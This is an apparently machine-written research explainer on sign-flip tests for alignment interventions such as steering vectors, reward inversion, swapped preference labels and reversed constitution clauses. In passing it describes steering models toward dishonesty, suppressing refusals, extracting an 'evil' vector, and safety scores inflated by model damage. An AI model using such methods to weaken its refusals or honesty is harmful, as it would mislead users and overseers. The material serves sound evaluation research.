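# Sign-flip tests: does an alignment intervention depend on its stated content?

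## What a sign-flip test is and how to read its result

A sign-flip test is a control experiment for methods that change how an AI model behaves. The experimenter applies the method once as designed and once with its content inverted, keeps everything else equal, and compares both results with the same model left alone. Suppose a method supposedly makes a chatbot more honest by strengthening honesty inside it. The inverted version should then make the chatbot less honest. If both versions make it more honest, the improvement may be perfectly real, but honesty is a poor explanation of it. (Statisticians have an unrelated permutation test of the same name.)

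A sign-flip test is meant to check whether an intervention on a model raises its safety benchmark score because of the intervention's stated content, or whether any disturbance of about the same size would have raised it. The stated content is whatever the intervention's makers say it works through, such as the concept they named a vector after or the wording of a principle. Interventions rarely have only one effect. Answers may get shorter or vaguer, or the model may lose track of long tasks, including harmful ones, and either change can raise a safety score even if the stated content contributes nothing. Few researchers have run a sign-flip test under that name. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that had other aims and happened to include both signs.

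### What the inverse is in each case

Before a language model produces the next word, its layers turn the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, so we can move it in a chosen direction. A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to the activations while the model runs to try to change its output.

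A steering vector is usually computed from two sets of texts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses code safety as an example. The model is run on safe and malicious prompts, and its activations at one layer are averaged for each set. The safe average minus the malicious average is the vector v. Steering replaces each activation h with h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength. Alex Turner's 2023 post about a small network that finds cheese in mazes gives a toy version with two numbers per layer, though the real vector had 32,768 entries. A maze with cheese produces activations (1, 3) and the same maze without cheese produces (0, 2), so the "cheese vector" is (1, 1). Subtracting it from activations of (0, 0) gives (−1, −1), which the network uses for the rest of its computation.

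The inverse of v is −v, which in practice means using the same coefficient with a minus sign. What −v points towards depends on the comparison texts used to build v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish a contrastive set of texts, which expresses the opposite concept, from a random set, which merely lacks the concept. Subtracting a joy vector built against sad texts pushes the output towards sadness. If the comparison texts were random, subtracting the vector pushes the output towards ordinary prose, so it should not be expected to become sad.

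Reward training changes the model's weights, so its effects last. The model produces answers, a grader gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum, or it may be a reward model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model as a language model that outputs a single number instead of predicting words, and is trained to give preferred responses higher numbers. The inverse of a reward r is −r. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports a real case of inversion, in which reinforcement learning used some graders that rewarded incorrect answers and others that rewarded correct ones. If the scores are 1 and 0, swapping them gives 1 − r rather than −r, but the constant has no effect in algorithms that compare each score with the average for the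 same question.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Its inverse swaps the marks. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) points out that each pair records a choice but not the rationale. A swap therefore reverses every difference between the two answers at once. If the chosen answers were kinder and also longer, the swapped data favours harsher, shorter answers.

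Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular way of training on such pairs. Let D be the model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one, less the same difference in a frozen reference copy of the model. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the loss as the average of −log σ(βD), where σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. Training lowers the loss by raising D, and swapping the pair turns D into −D. But swapping the labels may not reverse every change in the model, because D measures only the gap between the two answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) discusses how both answers can become less likely together while probability shifts to responses outside the pair. If this happens with both the original and the swapped labels, the two models will share a change that neither set of labels specifies.

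A constitution is a written list of principles or traits that developers use to generate or judge training data. When Anthropic published a new one for its model Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and responses in line with its values, and to rank possible responses. All of this can be used to train later models. The inverse of "prefer the more honest answer" is "prefer the less honest answer", but a document of many pages has no obvious opposite. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) therefore reverses only the clause that settles which of two values wins in a conflict, and keeps the surrounding clauses fixed. For example, a clause that puts privacy above helpfulness would become one that puts helpfulness above privacy. The experimenters used three wordings of each clause and five clause orders, which helps to separate the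 effect of the priority from that of the phrasing.

Every inverse needs a manipulation check, a separate measurement of whether the inverted content took hold. The post *Steering Llama 2 with Contrastive Activation Additions* includes an early example. It fine-tuned one model towards sycophantic answers (telling users what they want to hear) and another towards non-sycophantic answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question. On held-out questions, the models gave the kind of answer they were trained to give more than 95% of the time. Without such a check, when an inverted run changes nothing, we can't rule out that the inverted content never took hold.

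### Removal, neutral controls and the word "not"

Removing content is different from inverting it. Suppose an activation's component along an honesty direction is 3. Subtracting a vector of length 5 in that direction changes the component to −2, while ablation, which deletes the component, sets it to 0. If the component starts at −2, subtraction changes it to −7, but ablation raises it to 0 and so pushes the activation towards honesty. Zero also may not be a neutral value, which is a serious problem in the case of refusal.

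Reflecting an activation is different from a sign-flip test, which reverses the intervention rather than the model's state. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) draws a boundary between honest and dishonest activations and mirrors those on the dishonest side across it. If the boundary is at 1, a component of −2 moves to 4. Activations already on the honest side don't change. Whether an activation moves, and how far, therefore depends on where it starts, whereas adding or subtracting a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount.

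A neutral control keeps the whole procedure but fills it with content that has no bearing on the measured behaviour. This tests directly whether any similar disturbance would have had the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared ordinary difference-of-means vectors with three such controls: a vector of the same length, a vector computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and, most strictly, a vector that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. The real vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all the controls stayed near zero. When the intervention is a constitution, the control has to be a text. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained on a control corpus about "careful work", with scenarios from cooking, gardening or home repair that left out interpersonal conflict and trade-offs between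 people. The experimenters also balanced stock phrases across the two corpora, since a model might otherwise pick up a difference in tone.

A neutral control can't replace the inverse, though, because it estimates what the procedure does without relevant content and doesn't test whether the direction of that content matters.

Adding "not" to a principle does not always produce its opposite. A model can comply with "Do not prefer the more honest answer" by having no preference, whereas the opposite principle requires it to prefer the less honest answer. Similarly, "never lie" contains a negative word but means much the same as "tell the truth". Models also appear to handle negation separately from the thing negated. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracts directions for negation itself and uses them to add negation to a model's processing or remove it. Adding a "not" direction is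 a different intervention from subtracting an honesty direction, and there is no reason to expect the same behaviour from both.

### Splitting the effect in two

Let B be the result at baseline, P the result with the original intervention and N the result with its inverse. Two quantities then summarise the test:

content-dependent part = (P − N) / 2

shared part = (P + N) / 2 − B

The shared part is the change from baseline that both versions produce. The content-dependent part changes sign when the content is inverted. The original result is therefore the baseline plus both parts, and the inverted result is the baseline plus the shared part minus the content-dependent part.

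Suppose a model misbehaves on 40% of test prompts. An honesty intervention lowers this to 20%, and the inverse intervention lowers it to 24%. The shared part of the effect is (20 + 24)/2 − 40, or −18 percentage points. The content-dependent part is (20 − 24)/2, or −2 points. So 90% of the honesty intervention's improvement does not depend on the direction of its content. A paper that tested only the honesty intervention would miss this and report that the method halves misbehaviour. That is still true, and may be enough for someone who only cares about the score. But the result gives very little reason to think that the model's honesty changed, or that the improvement will carry over to settings where honesty matters.

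The shared part is an arithmetic summary of the two runs, and it doesn't identify a mechanism. Both runs in the example might have reduced misbehaviour by making the model terser. Or the original intervention might have reduced it by making the model more honest, as claimed, while the inverse reduced it by disrupting the model's plans. The shared part would be the same in either case. Telling these cases apart requires reading the outputs or measuring something besides misbehaviour.

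In steering, the coefficient can take any value. If f(α) is the score at coefficient α, the content-dependent part is the odd part of f, and the shared part is the even part minus f(0). For small coefficients and a smooth curve, these are roughly f′(0)·α and ½·f″(0)·α², respectively, so halving the coefficient roughly halves the content-dependent part and cuts the shared part to about a quarter. With a small enough coefficient, flipping the sign will therefore nearly reverse the change in score for any vector that has a first-order effect on it, regardless of the vector's label. Testing several coefficients on each side of zero is more informative than testing a single pair. *VSPO* (2026), a training method with a different purpose, already uses coefficients of −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, with the zero and negative runs as a local reference for the positive ones.

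### Why percentages mislead near a floor or ceiling

A behaviour that occurs 2% of the time can fall by at most 2 percentage points but rise by up to 98. An intervention that is equally strong in both directions can therefore look one-sided when its effects are measured in percentage points.

Log-odds remove this distortion. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, rises without limit as p approaches 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0. Some evidence suggests that steering acts evenly on this scale. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would say statements typical of a given persona, such as a psychopathic one. They varied both the steering coefficient and the number of persona-matching examples in the prompt. They modelled steering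 as a constant shift in log-odds, proportional to the coefficient and added to the effect of the examples. On held-out coefficients, their predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B.

Equal and opposite shifts in log-odds can produce unequal changes in percentage points. From a 2% baseline, whose log-odds are about −3.89, a shift of +1.5 gives 8.4% and a shift of −1.5 gives 0.45%. The behaviour rises by 6.4 points in one direction and falls by only about 1.6 in the other, so the formulas above give a content-dependent part of about 4 points and a shared part of +2.4. The shared part appears only because the changes are measured in percentage points. At a 98% baseline, the same shifts give 99.55% and 91.6%, so the decrease is larger than the increase.

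In log-odds, the earlier example's drops from 40% to 20% and 24% have a shared part of −0.86 and a content-dependent part of −0.12. The shared part is still much larger, so the imbalance was not an artefact of measuring in percentage points.

Ceiling effects occur in practice. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten language models on four principles of medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, the duty to do good for the patient, were already high at baseline and barely changed under any constitution, while scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed most. Someone who tested only beneficence might have concluded that a constitution's wording makes no difference.

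Log-odds have limits. Bigelow and colleagues found that their regularity breaks down at large coefficients. They tested steering and prompt examples, so an even shift in log-odds is an assumption for rewards or constitutions. An observed rate of exactly zero also has no finite log-odds, and in a test with 200 prompts, 0.45% is about one case, which is too few to be informative on any scale. Reporting the raw percentages alongside the log-odds is therefore sensible.

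### The possible outcomes

The table gives an invented example of each outcome for interventions meant to reduce misbehaviour. The score is the percentage of prompts on which the model misbehaves, with a baseline of 40%. In the last row, the score is instead the percentage of answers that are coherent, with a baseline of 95%.

| Outcome | Original | Inverse | Content-dependent part | Shared part | Reading at first sight |
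|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror reversal | 20 | 60 | −20 | 0 | The content does the work |
| One-sided effect | 20 | 40 | −10 | −10 | Content matters, but one direction has no purchase |
| Same effect from both signs | 20 | 24 | −2 | −18 | The content does little |
| Effect opposite to the label | 60 | 20 | +20 | 0 | Content matters, but the label or sign is wrong |
| Damage from both signs | 60 | 58 | +1 | −36 | The intervention harms the model either way |

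The theory of steering predicts mirror reversal for a target concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the concept's probability rises steadily along an S-curve as the coefficient goes from negative to positive. They tested this on eleven language models, using a second model to judge whether the concept was present in the output, and mostly found the predicted shape. Reversal is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would have the same effect. It doesn't establish that the vector is labelled correctly, because something correlated with honesty, such as formality, would also reverse.

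One-sided effects appeared in early work. Turner found that adding a "top-right vector" drew the maze network towards the top-right corner, while subtracting it had little effect, and wrote, "I wish I knew why". The cheese vector showed the opposite pattern: subtracting it made the network ignore cheese, but adding it did not increase cheese-seeking. A floor or ceiling effect is the mundane explanation and the first to rule out. Splitting the result into content and shared parts is least helpful here, because a purely one-sided effect always divides into equal halves, which could suggest two processes where there may be only one.

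Some asymmetries come from the comparison rather than the vector. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers generated prose between calm and storm, and found that steering from calm to storm is easier than the reverse. But the runs steered toward storm began from calm passages, and the runs steered toward calm began from stormy ones. The sign and the starting point changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

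The best-known case of both signs having the same effect comes from reward training in mathematics. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard benchmarks even when training rewarded incorrect answers. Random rewards, a neutral control, raised one model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The gains were small or absent in the Llama and OLMo2 model families. One explanation, from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), is that the prompt already draws useful behaviour out of some models before this training, and even random rewards can reinforce it.

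When the original and the inverse both lower misbehaviour, a neutral control such as a random vector or reward helps explain why. If the control lowers misbehaviour as much as they do, the likely cause is a generic disturbance. If the control has no effect, something about this particular content matters, but its sign does not. This could happen if pushing the model out of its normal range along one sensitive axis lowers misbehaviour in either direction.

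An effect opposite to the label is easy to mistake for a failed method. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes vectors that separate texts with a concept from texts without it very well, yet suppress the concept when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked a text with the concept above a text without it 97% of the time, but the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the coefficient rose. In such a case, the content-dependent part of the effect is large but has the wrong sign. An experimenter who tried only positive coefficients would see a harmful intervention and miss that a negative coefficient makes it useful.

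Steering normally does damage with both signs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, prediction error near zero rises in proportion to α², with no linear term. To leading order, then, all the damage is in the shared part, which is the same for both signs. In their experiments, the error curve was U-shaped around zero for every model they tried. Damage can be mistaken for safety, because a model that produces gibberish also produces no working instructions for a crime. Herbster and colleagues guard against this by having a judge score the trait and the coherence of each response separately, and by accepting only settings that keep at least 90% of the baseline's coherence. Torop and colleagues go further and count every degraded response as a failure, giving it the lowest concept score when the aim is to promote the concept and the highest when the aim is to suppress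 it.

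## Three views of what reversal shows

People who agree on the results of a sign-flip test can still disagree about what they show. One view, which we can call the control view, is that an intervention controls a concept only if it can push behaviour both ways. The placebo view is that if opposite or meaningless content brings the same benefit, the benefit comes from the procedure. The asymmetry view is that one-way effects are to be expected from any trained model and don't count against the content. These are tendencies more than camps. Few of the researchers whose work supports them set out to run a sign-flip test, and some of their results support more than one view.

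### Control in both directions

The control view starts from the fact that a simple classifier can often read a concept off a model's activations even if the model makes no use of it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Predicting refusals from a layer's activations establishes an association. The stronger claim that the activations affect refusals needs stronger evidence, which researchers can get by changing the activations and seeing the refusal rate move.

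They also use the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. In the control view, subtracting a vector serves the same purpose as the magnet. Adding an honesty vector or a random disturbance might reduce misbehaviour, but we wouldn't expect subtracting the random one to bring the misbehaviour back.

Some experimenters already select for content-dependent effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* chooses the layer to steer by subtracting the behaviour score at coefficient −1 from the score at +1 and finding where the difference is largest. That difference is twice the content-dependent part of the effect. A second pass scores nearby layers by adding the best gain from any positive coefficient to the best gain from any negative one. This pass counts both directions but doesn't require a gain in each, so a layer that gains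 0.30 in one direction and nothing in the other would score higher than a layer that gains 0.10 in each.

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) requires reversal by making it part of the training objective. The method starts with 800 pairs of prompts that are identical except that one describes the model as honest and the other as dishonest. Clark stops the model before it answers, when the two sets of activations are about 95% the same, and reasons that whatever will make the answers differ must lie in the remaining difference, d.

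Clark then trains an adapter, a small adjustable change to the model's weights, with a dial α that can stand at −1, 0 or +1. Turning the dial to +1 changes the difference between the honest and dishonest activations by some amount δ₊, and turning it to −1 changes it by δ₋. The core of the training objective is the product

cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and −1 for two that point opposite ways. If both settings push along d with a cosine of 0.8, the product is +0.64. If one pushes along it and the other against it, the product is −0.64. Training drives the product down, so it favours adapters whose two settings have opposite effects inside the model.

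Opposite internal shifts could still produce gibberish, or just make the model more emphatic about the answer it was already going to give. Clark therefore adds two constraints. The first limits how far the adapter can change the probabilities of the next word, and the limit is looser where the model was already unsure. The second requires the model's preference between two contrasted answers to be above the baseline at one end of the dial and below it at the other, so the three settings should run in order from dishonest through unchanged to honest. Because training doesn't determine which end is honest, Clark checks this afterwards on a small validation set.

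Reversal on the training prompts would prove little, since the training objective rewards it. A more informative test used 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values, such as loyalty. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, steering flipped the answer to 29.9% of the honesty questions, and only 1.9% flipped the wrong way. Simply telling the model to be honest or dishonest flipped 10.0%, and a conventional steering vector flipped none.

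Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, build in two-way control by another route. Their method, Concept DAS, appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. Their complaint about ordinary steering is that someone has to pick the strength by hand, and a bad choice pushes activations to values the model never produces by itself. During training, Concept DAS replaces a value where ordinary steering adds one:

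new h = h + (a − w·h)w

Here w is a learned direction of length 1, w·h is the activation's current component along w, and a is the same model's component along w on a different prompt. If the current component is −1 and the other prompt's is 3, the method adds 4. If the current component is already 3, the method adds nothing, whereas a fixed vector of length 4 along w would raise it to 7.

Training works on matched prompts with and without the concept. Bao and colleagues copy the component from the prompt with the concept into the one without it, and train w so that the model's whole distribution over next words matches the one it naturally produces with the concept present. They also do the reverse, and the objective adds the two errors, so w is trained for both directions. The strengths used in training therefore come from the model's own range. Tuning the strength still matters when using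 the finished vector. In one test on AxBench, a large steering benchmark, the method scored 0.12 at a strength of 1 and 0.63 at a tuned strength.

The refusal tests measured how well each method could cause refusals and how well it could suppress them, both out of 100. On Llama-3.1-8B, Concept DAS scored 100 for causing refusals and 91 for suppressing them, while an ordinary difference-of-means vector scored 99 and 16. A competing method trained on preferences scored 100 and 80, but suppressing refusal with it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 36 points. Concept DAS did not lower the MMLU score. On the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, however, Concept DAS scored 100 for causing refusals and only 30 for suppressing them, even though it is trained to do both.

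### When a placebo works as well

Some people came to the placebo view through results they didn't expect. One team took models that other researchers had trained on eleven written characters, including good, humorous and covertly malicious ones. The team fine-tuned each model on harmful data to test for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. In one of the two model families tested, every character gave some protection, including the malicious one. Contrary to the team's expectation, the sycophantic character was not the most vulnerable.

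The team came to suspect that the character-training pipeline mattered more than the traits that went into it. The pipeline has a model practise its trait across many different situations and then write reflections on its own conduct. The team thought this might teach the model to judge what a situation calls for, whatever the trait. A critic offered a simpler explanation: any extra fine-tuning might make a model harder to shift later. The team's proposed controls included a constitution with empty traits, such as reading a message before replying to it, and a comparable amount of fine-tuning with no constitution. If both protected the model, that would support the critic's explanation. If only the empty constitution did, that would suggest the protection came from something in the pipeline, but not which part.

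In a drug trial, patients who take a pill may improve because they receive attention or expect to get better, so researchers give other patients a pill with no drug in it. *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) turns this logic into a rule with two gates. An intervention must first beat doing nothing, and must then beat a placebo of the same form. If it passes only the first gate, its benefit comes from its form. İşcan reports an earlier case in which a prompt that drew on Karl Popper's philosophy of science improved results because of its structure, not its Popperian vocabulary.

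İşcan tested whether small code-writing models repair their failed programs better when they are told what went wrong. One placebo kept the layout of the error report but removed its content. Across 40 hard tasks, with four attempts at each, models that saw the real errors passed the public tests on 10, and models that saw the empty report passed on 12. İşcan also used an adapter to train error information into the weights. It solved 8 tasks, the same number as with no adapter, and an adapter trained on scrambled errors solved 10.

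The weight result is a failure at the first gate, so there was no benefit for either content or form to explain. İşcan also warns that these results don't show that the real and empty versions are equivalent, which would need a separate test. That seems right, given differences of two tasks in 40. A placebo also has to match the real intervention in number of attempts as well as wording. Elsewhere in the project, an apparent gain of 6 percentage points vanished once İşcan gave every arm the same number of attempts.

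Researchers in image recognition had this argument years earlier. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly led a network to its classification. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately retrained networks on shuffled labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Plain gradient maps did change. Maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation hardly did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. People had found these maps convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can find from the image alone.

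Later work questioned the check itself. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that some of the failures came from the choice of tasks rather than from the maps. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that randomising a network from the top down tends to leave the strongest channels strong, so even a good map should change only partly. The randomised network, meant as a placebo, still kept some of the original's structure. A shuffled vector or a bland constitution could have the same problem.

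The other precedent, a clear placebo result, concerns in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt. Min and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. Showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format helped, but whether each label was right seemed to matter little.

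Random labels are a neutral control, so they don't test what happens when the content is reversed. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this by flipping the labels in the prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Small models mostly ignored the flip. Large models followed it often enough to score below chance against the true labels. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made models rely more on the ordinary meanings of the words. Tests on small models alone would have suggested that the labels had no effect.

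Measuring only accuracy can also hide an effect. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of +3 for the ordinary label, a probability of about 95%. Correct examples add 2 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to about 99%. Flipped examples subtract 2, which lowers it to about 73%. The model's top answer is the same in all three cases, so accuracy doesn't change. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024) measured probabilities as well as accuracy and found that predictions almost always depended on the labels in the prompt, though those labels did not easily override preferences learned in training.

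### Why one-way effects may be normal

The asymmetry view concerns those preferences, which are defaults left by training. An intervention that agrees with a default can change little, while one that opposes it has to overcome the training that produced it. Pushing a model towards a behaviour may also involve different internal mechanisms from pushing it away, and refusal is the most studied candidate for this kind of asymmetry. If this view is right, a test that requires reversed content to produce an equal and opposite effect will often fail interventions that do depend on their content.

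In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built persona vectors (steering vectors for character traits) for 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits ranged from empathy in a clinician to sarcasm, patience with schoolchildren and resourcefulness in an agent. The researchers prefer to think of a map that records where a model already stands and where it can go, rather than treating each vector as a slider.

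They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, then again at increasing steering strengths. A trait was "natural" if it started at 70 or more and gained at most 10 points, and "steerable" if it started lower and gained at least 10. It was "intractable" if it started low and barely changed, or if they couldn't get a usable vector for it. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was intractable. All nine agentic traits were natural in both models. The traits that responded best to steering were mostly ones that training discourages, such as hyperbole, hallucination and impoliteness.

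The defaults also look like products of training. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results judged 7 of the 17 clinician traits desirable. All six traits that were natural in both models were among those seven, and none of the ten undesirable traits was a default.

Pairs of traits also don't behave like independent sliders. Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once for all 171 pairs of general traits in Qwen3-8B. In 40 pairs, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when each was added alone. All 40 combined two steerable traits, and none included a default.

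However, the audit supports the asymmetry view less directly than it first appears to. Zeng and colleagues only added their vectors. They ran no systematic tests with negative strengths and no random-vector controls, and they list both as limitations. They found a difference between traits, but the asymmetry view needs a difference between the two signs of a single vector. Part of the difference between traits may also be a ceiling effect. The map does yield the prediction that subtracting the vector for a natural trait should do far more than adding it. If empathy, for example, were as hard to lower as to raise, a ceiling would no longer explain why its vector has so little effect.

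### Where the views part

The three views interpret one result from Clark very differently. In an example run, OLMo-3-7B-Think had an honesty score of 0.3 with no persona prompt, and −0.4 whether it was told to be honest or dishonest. The content-dependent part is therefore zero and the shared part is −0.7. On the control view, prompting cannot steer honesty in this model. On the placebo view, being asked to play any character changes the answers. Clark's explanation, that the model resists attempts to give it a persona, is closest to the asymmetry view. But that would be a strange kind of resistance, since both instructions lowered the score by the same large amount, and only the instruction to be honest had the opposite of its intended effect.

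**Was the inverse a true inverse?** A safety-trained model told to be dishonest will often refuse, or remark that it is only pretending. The experimenter has then compared an honest persona with a refusal, so equal scores are little evidence about honesty. In the character-training study, the malicious character's constitution included an instruction to hide its malice, so a judge who read only the surface of the answers may have missed it. Bao and colleagues' method represents the opposite of a concept by the model's activations on prompts without that concept, which may capture its absence rather than its opposite. Someone who believes the content matters can nearly always object that the inverse was a poor one. The manipulation check prevents this objection from excusing every unwelcome result, provided the experimenter settles on the check before seeing the result.

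The control view is weakest on whether the reversal is specific to the named concept. In AntiPaSTO, the same steering that flipped 29.9% of Gemma-3-1B's honesty answers also flipped 47% of its answers to control questions on topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours. Prompting flipped 13.4% of the control answers. In the OLMo run, changing the steering setting from −1 to +1 raised the honesty score from −0.2 to 0.6, a content-dependent part of 0.4, and the maths score from −0.3 to 0.7, a content-dependent part of 0.5. Clark's adapter clearly controls something in both directions, and a placebo advocate would struggle to attribute that to generic disturbance, but it is much less clear that what it controls is honesty.

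Joshi and colleagues explain why more runs of the same kind wouldn't show which label is correct. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can use that data to determine which of the two it has found. Several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and a reversal rules out some of them but leaves more than one. Separating honesty from, say, a general tendency to agree with the expected answer requires cases where the two lead to different answers.

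A failed reversal could mean that the content is missing or that the model has a strong prior. If the cause is a strong prior, a larger dose should overcome it or at least shift the log-odds, and the same direction should resist every time. If the content is missing, neither should happen. Across 500 training runs on several models, Clark found that the resisting direction was mostly unstable, with only 8% of questions leaning the same way regardless of the random seed. This is evidence against the idea that one-way effects reflect a model's settled values, at least for this method. The Qwen3 models were an exception, with a consistent overall bias that made dishonesty the easier direction.

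Even repeated failure to induce a trait can mislead us. Zeng and colleagues couldn't extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b by their standard method because the model refused to write the examples they needed. They then extracted a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The evil score peaked at about 62 out of 100, although in some answers the model returned to refusing partway through its reasoning. On the asymmetry view, the original model already contained the evil content, but a strong prior suppressed it. However, the vector came from a model with different training, and there was no random vector for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the evil was already in the original and how much the vector added.

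## Do adding and subtracting a steering vector have opposite effects?

Adding and subtracting a steering vector sometimes have opposite effects, over a limited range of strengths. Many experimenters, including Zeng and colleagues, only add their vectors, and several who also subtract them changed something else besides the sign.

### What a dial would look like

Most of the vectors below are difference-of-means vectors, the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another. Suppose activations along the vector average 5 on texts with the trait and 2 on texts without it, so the vector has length 3. Adding it to an activation at 2 gives 5, which is within the model's normal range. Subtracting it gives −1, which may be outside that range. If the activation starts at 5, adding the vector overshoots to 8, while subtracting it gives 2. So at the same strength, adding the vector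 can be harmless and subtracting it disruptive, or the reverse, depending on the prompt.

The same coefficient can also produce a larger change in one experiment than in another. Activations vary in length between layers and model families, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. If an activation has length 400, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 20. Some of the experiments below use this kind of scale and others multiply the raw vector, so a strength of 0.06 in one can produce a larger change than 1.0 in another.

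If adding and subtracting a vector have opposite effects, a plot of the trait score against the coefficient rises from left to right, passes through the unsteered score at zero, and flattens only near the ends of the scoring scale. Coherence should be highest near zero and fall on both sides. Counts of single words are a poor substitute for the trait score. In their simplified model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the coefficient increases, most words belonging to the target concept become more likely up to a peak and then less likely, even while the concept's total probability keeps rising. When the coefficient is large enough, the model puts nearly all its probability on the few words most characteristic of the target texts or, if the coefficient is negative, of the comparison texts.

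The score may change when the vector is added but not when it is subtracted, or the reverse. If a floor or ceiling is the cause, starting from the other end of the scale should reverse which side stays flat. If steering has pushed the activations outside their normal range, the output should become less coherent as the score stops changing. If the direction correlates with the behaviour but doesn't cause it, the score should stay flat on both sides, even if the direction accurately separates texts that show the behaviour from texts that don't.

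### An analogy vector that works both ways

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) found that adding and subtracting a steering vector had close to opposite effects. For each of 600 topics, such as how bar codes work, Xu paired a prompt for a technical explanation with a prompt for an analogy. Xu then averaged the difference in activations at the end of the prompts to get an analogy vector. A second model scored answers on new topics from 1 to 5 for the quality of their analogies.

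In Gemma-2-9B-IT, adding the vector to prompts that asked for a literal explanation raised analogy quality by 0.79, from 2.74 to 3.53. Subtracting it from prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered analogy quality by 0.81, from 3.22 to 2.41. Random vectors of the same length left the overall score, which combines analogy quality with fluency and instruction-following, at about 3.22.

The match is less exact than it looks, because the tests of adding and subtracting the vector started from different prompts. The paper's appendix describes the subtraction test differently, as a run on literal prompts in which analogy words such as "imagine" fell from one or two per answer to none. The figure 3.22 is also the unsteered *overall* score on literal prompts, so one of the reported figures may be mislabelled. Subtraction reduced analogies in both descriptions, but I would not rely on the near-equality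 of the two changes.

Changing the prompts made sense, though, because the literal answers had almost no analogy for subtraction to remove. When 15 people rated a sample of answers from three models on the same scale, the unsteered literal ones averaged only 1.32. Adding and subtracting the vector on both kinds of prompt would have solved this problem while keeping the effect of the sign separate from that of the starting point.

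The useful range of coefficients was also small. Gemma-2's scores peaked at a coefficient of 1.0 and collapsed at 1.5 and above, while Qwen-2.5 models were still improving at 2.0. An early version of the vector pointed partly towards the word "Imagine", and at 2.0 it made Gemma repeat that word up to 40 times in an answer. These answers would have scored well on a keyword count, but their judged quality fell to 1.4. Removing the word's direction from the vector eliminated over 90% of the repetition and shortened the vector by at most 5%.

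### When the model is already at one end

On the asymmetry view, subtracting the vector for a trait the model already has should do far more than adding it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test this fairly directly in *PERSONA*. They built vectors for ten personality traits, the two poles of each "Big Five" dimension used in psychology, and had a judge score each trait from 0 to 100. They used the same evaluation questions at every coefficient, so the adding and subtracting arms share a baseline. The table shows five of the traits and the two parts of the effect, calculated from their scores.

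| Trait | Subtracted (−1) | Unsteered | Added (+1) | Content-dependent part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 12.4 | −12.2 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 21.0 | −2.9 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 19.5 | +13.1 |
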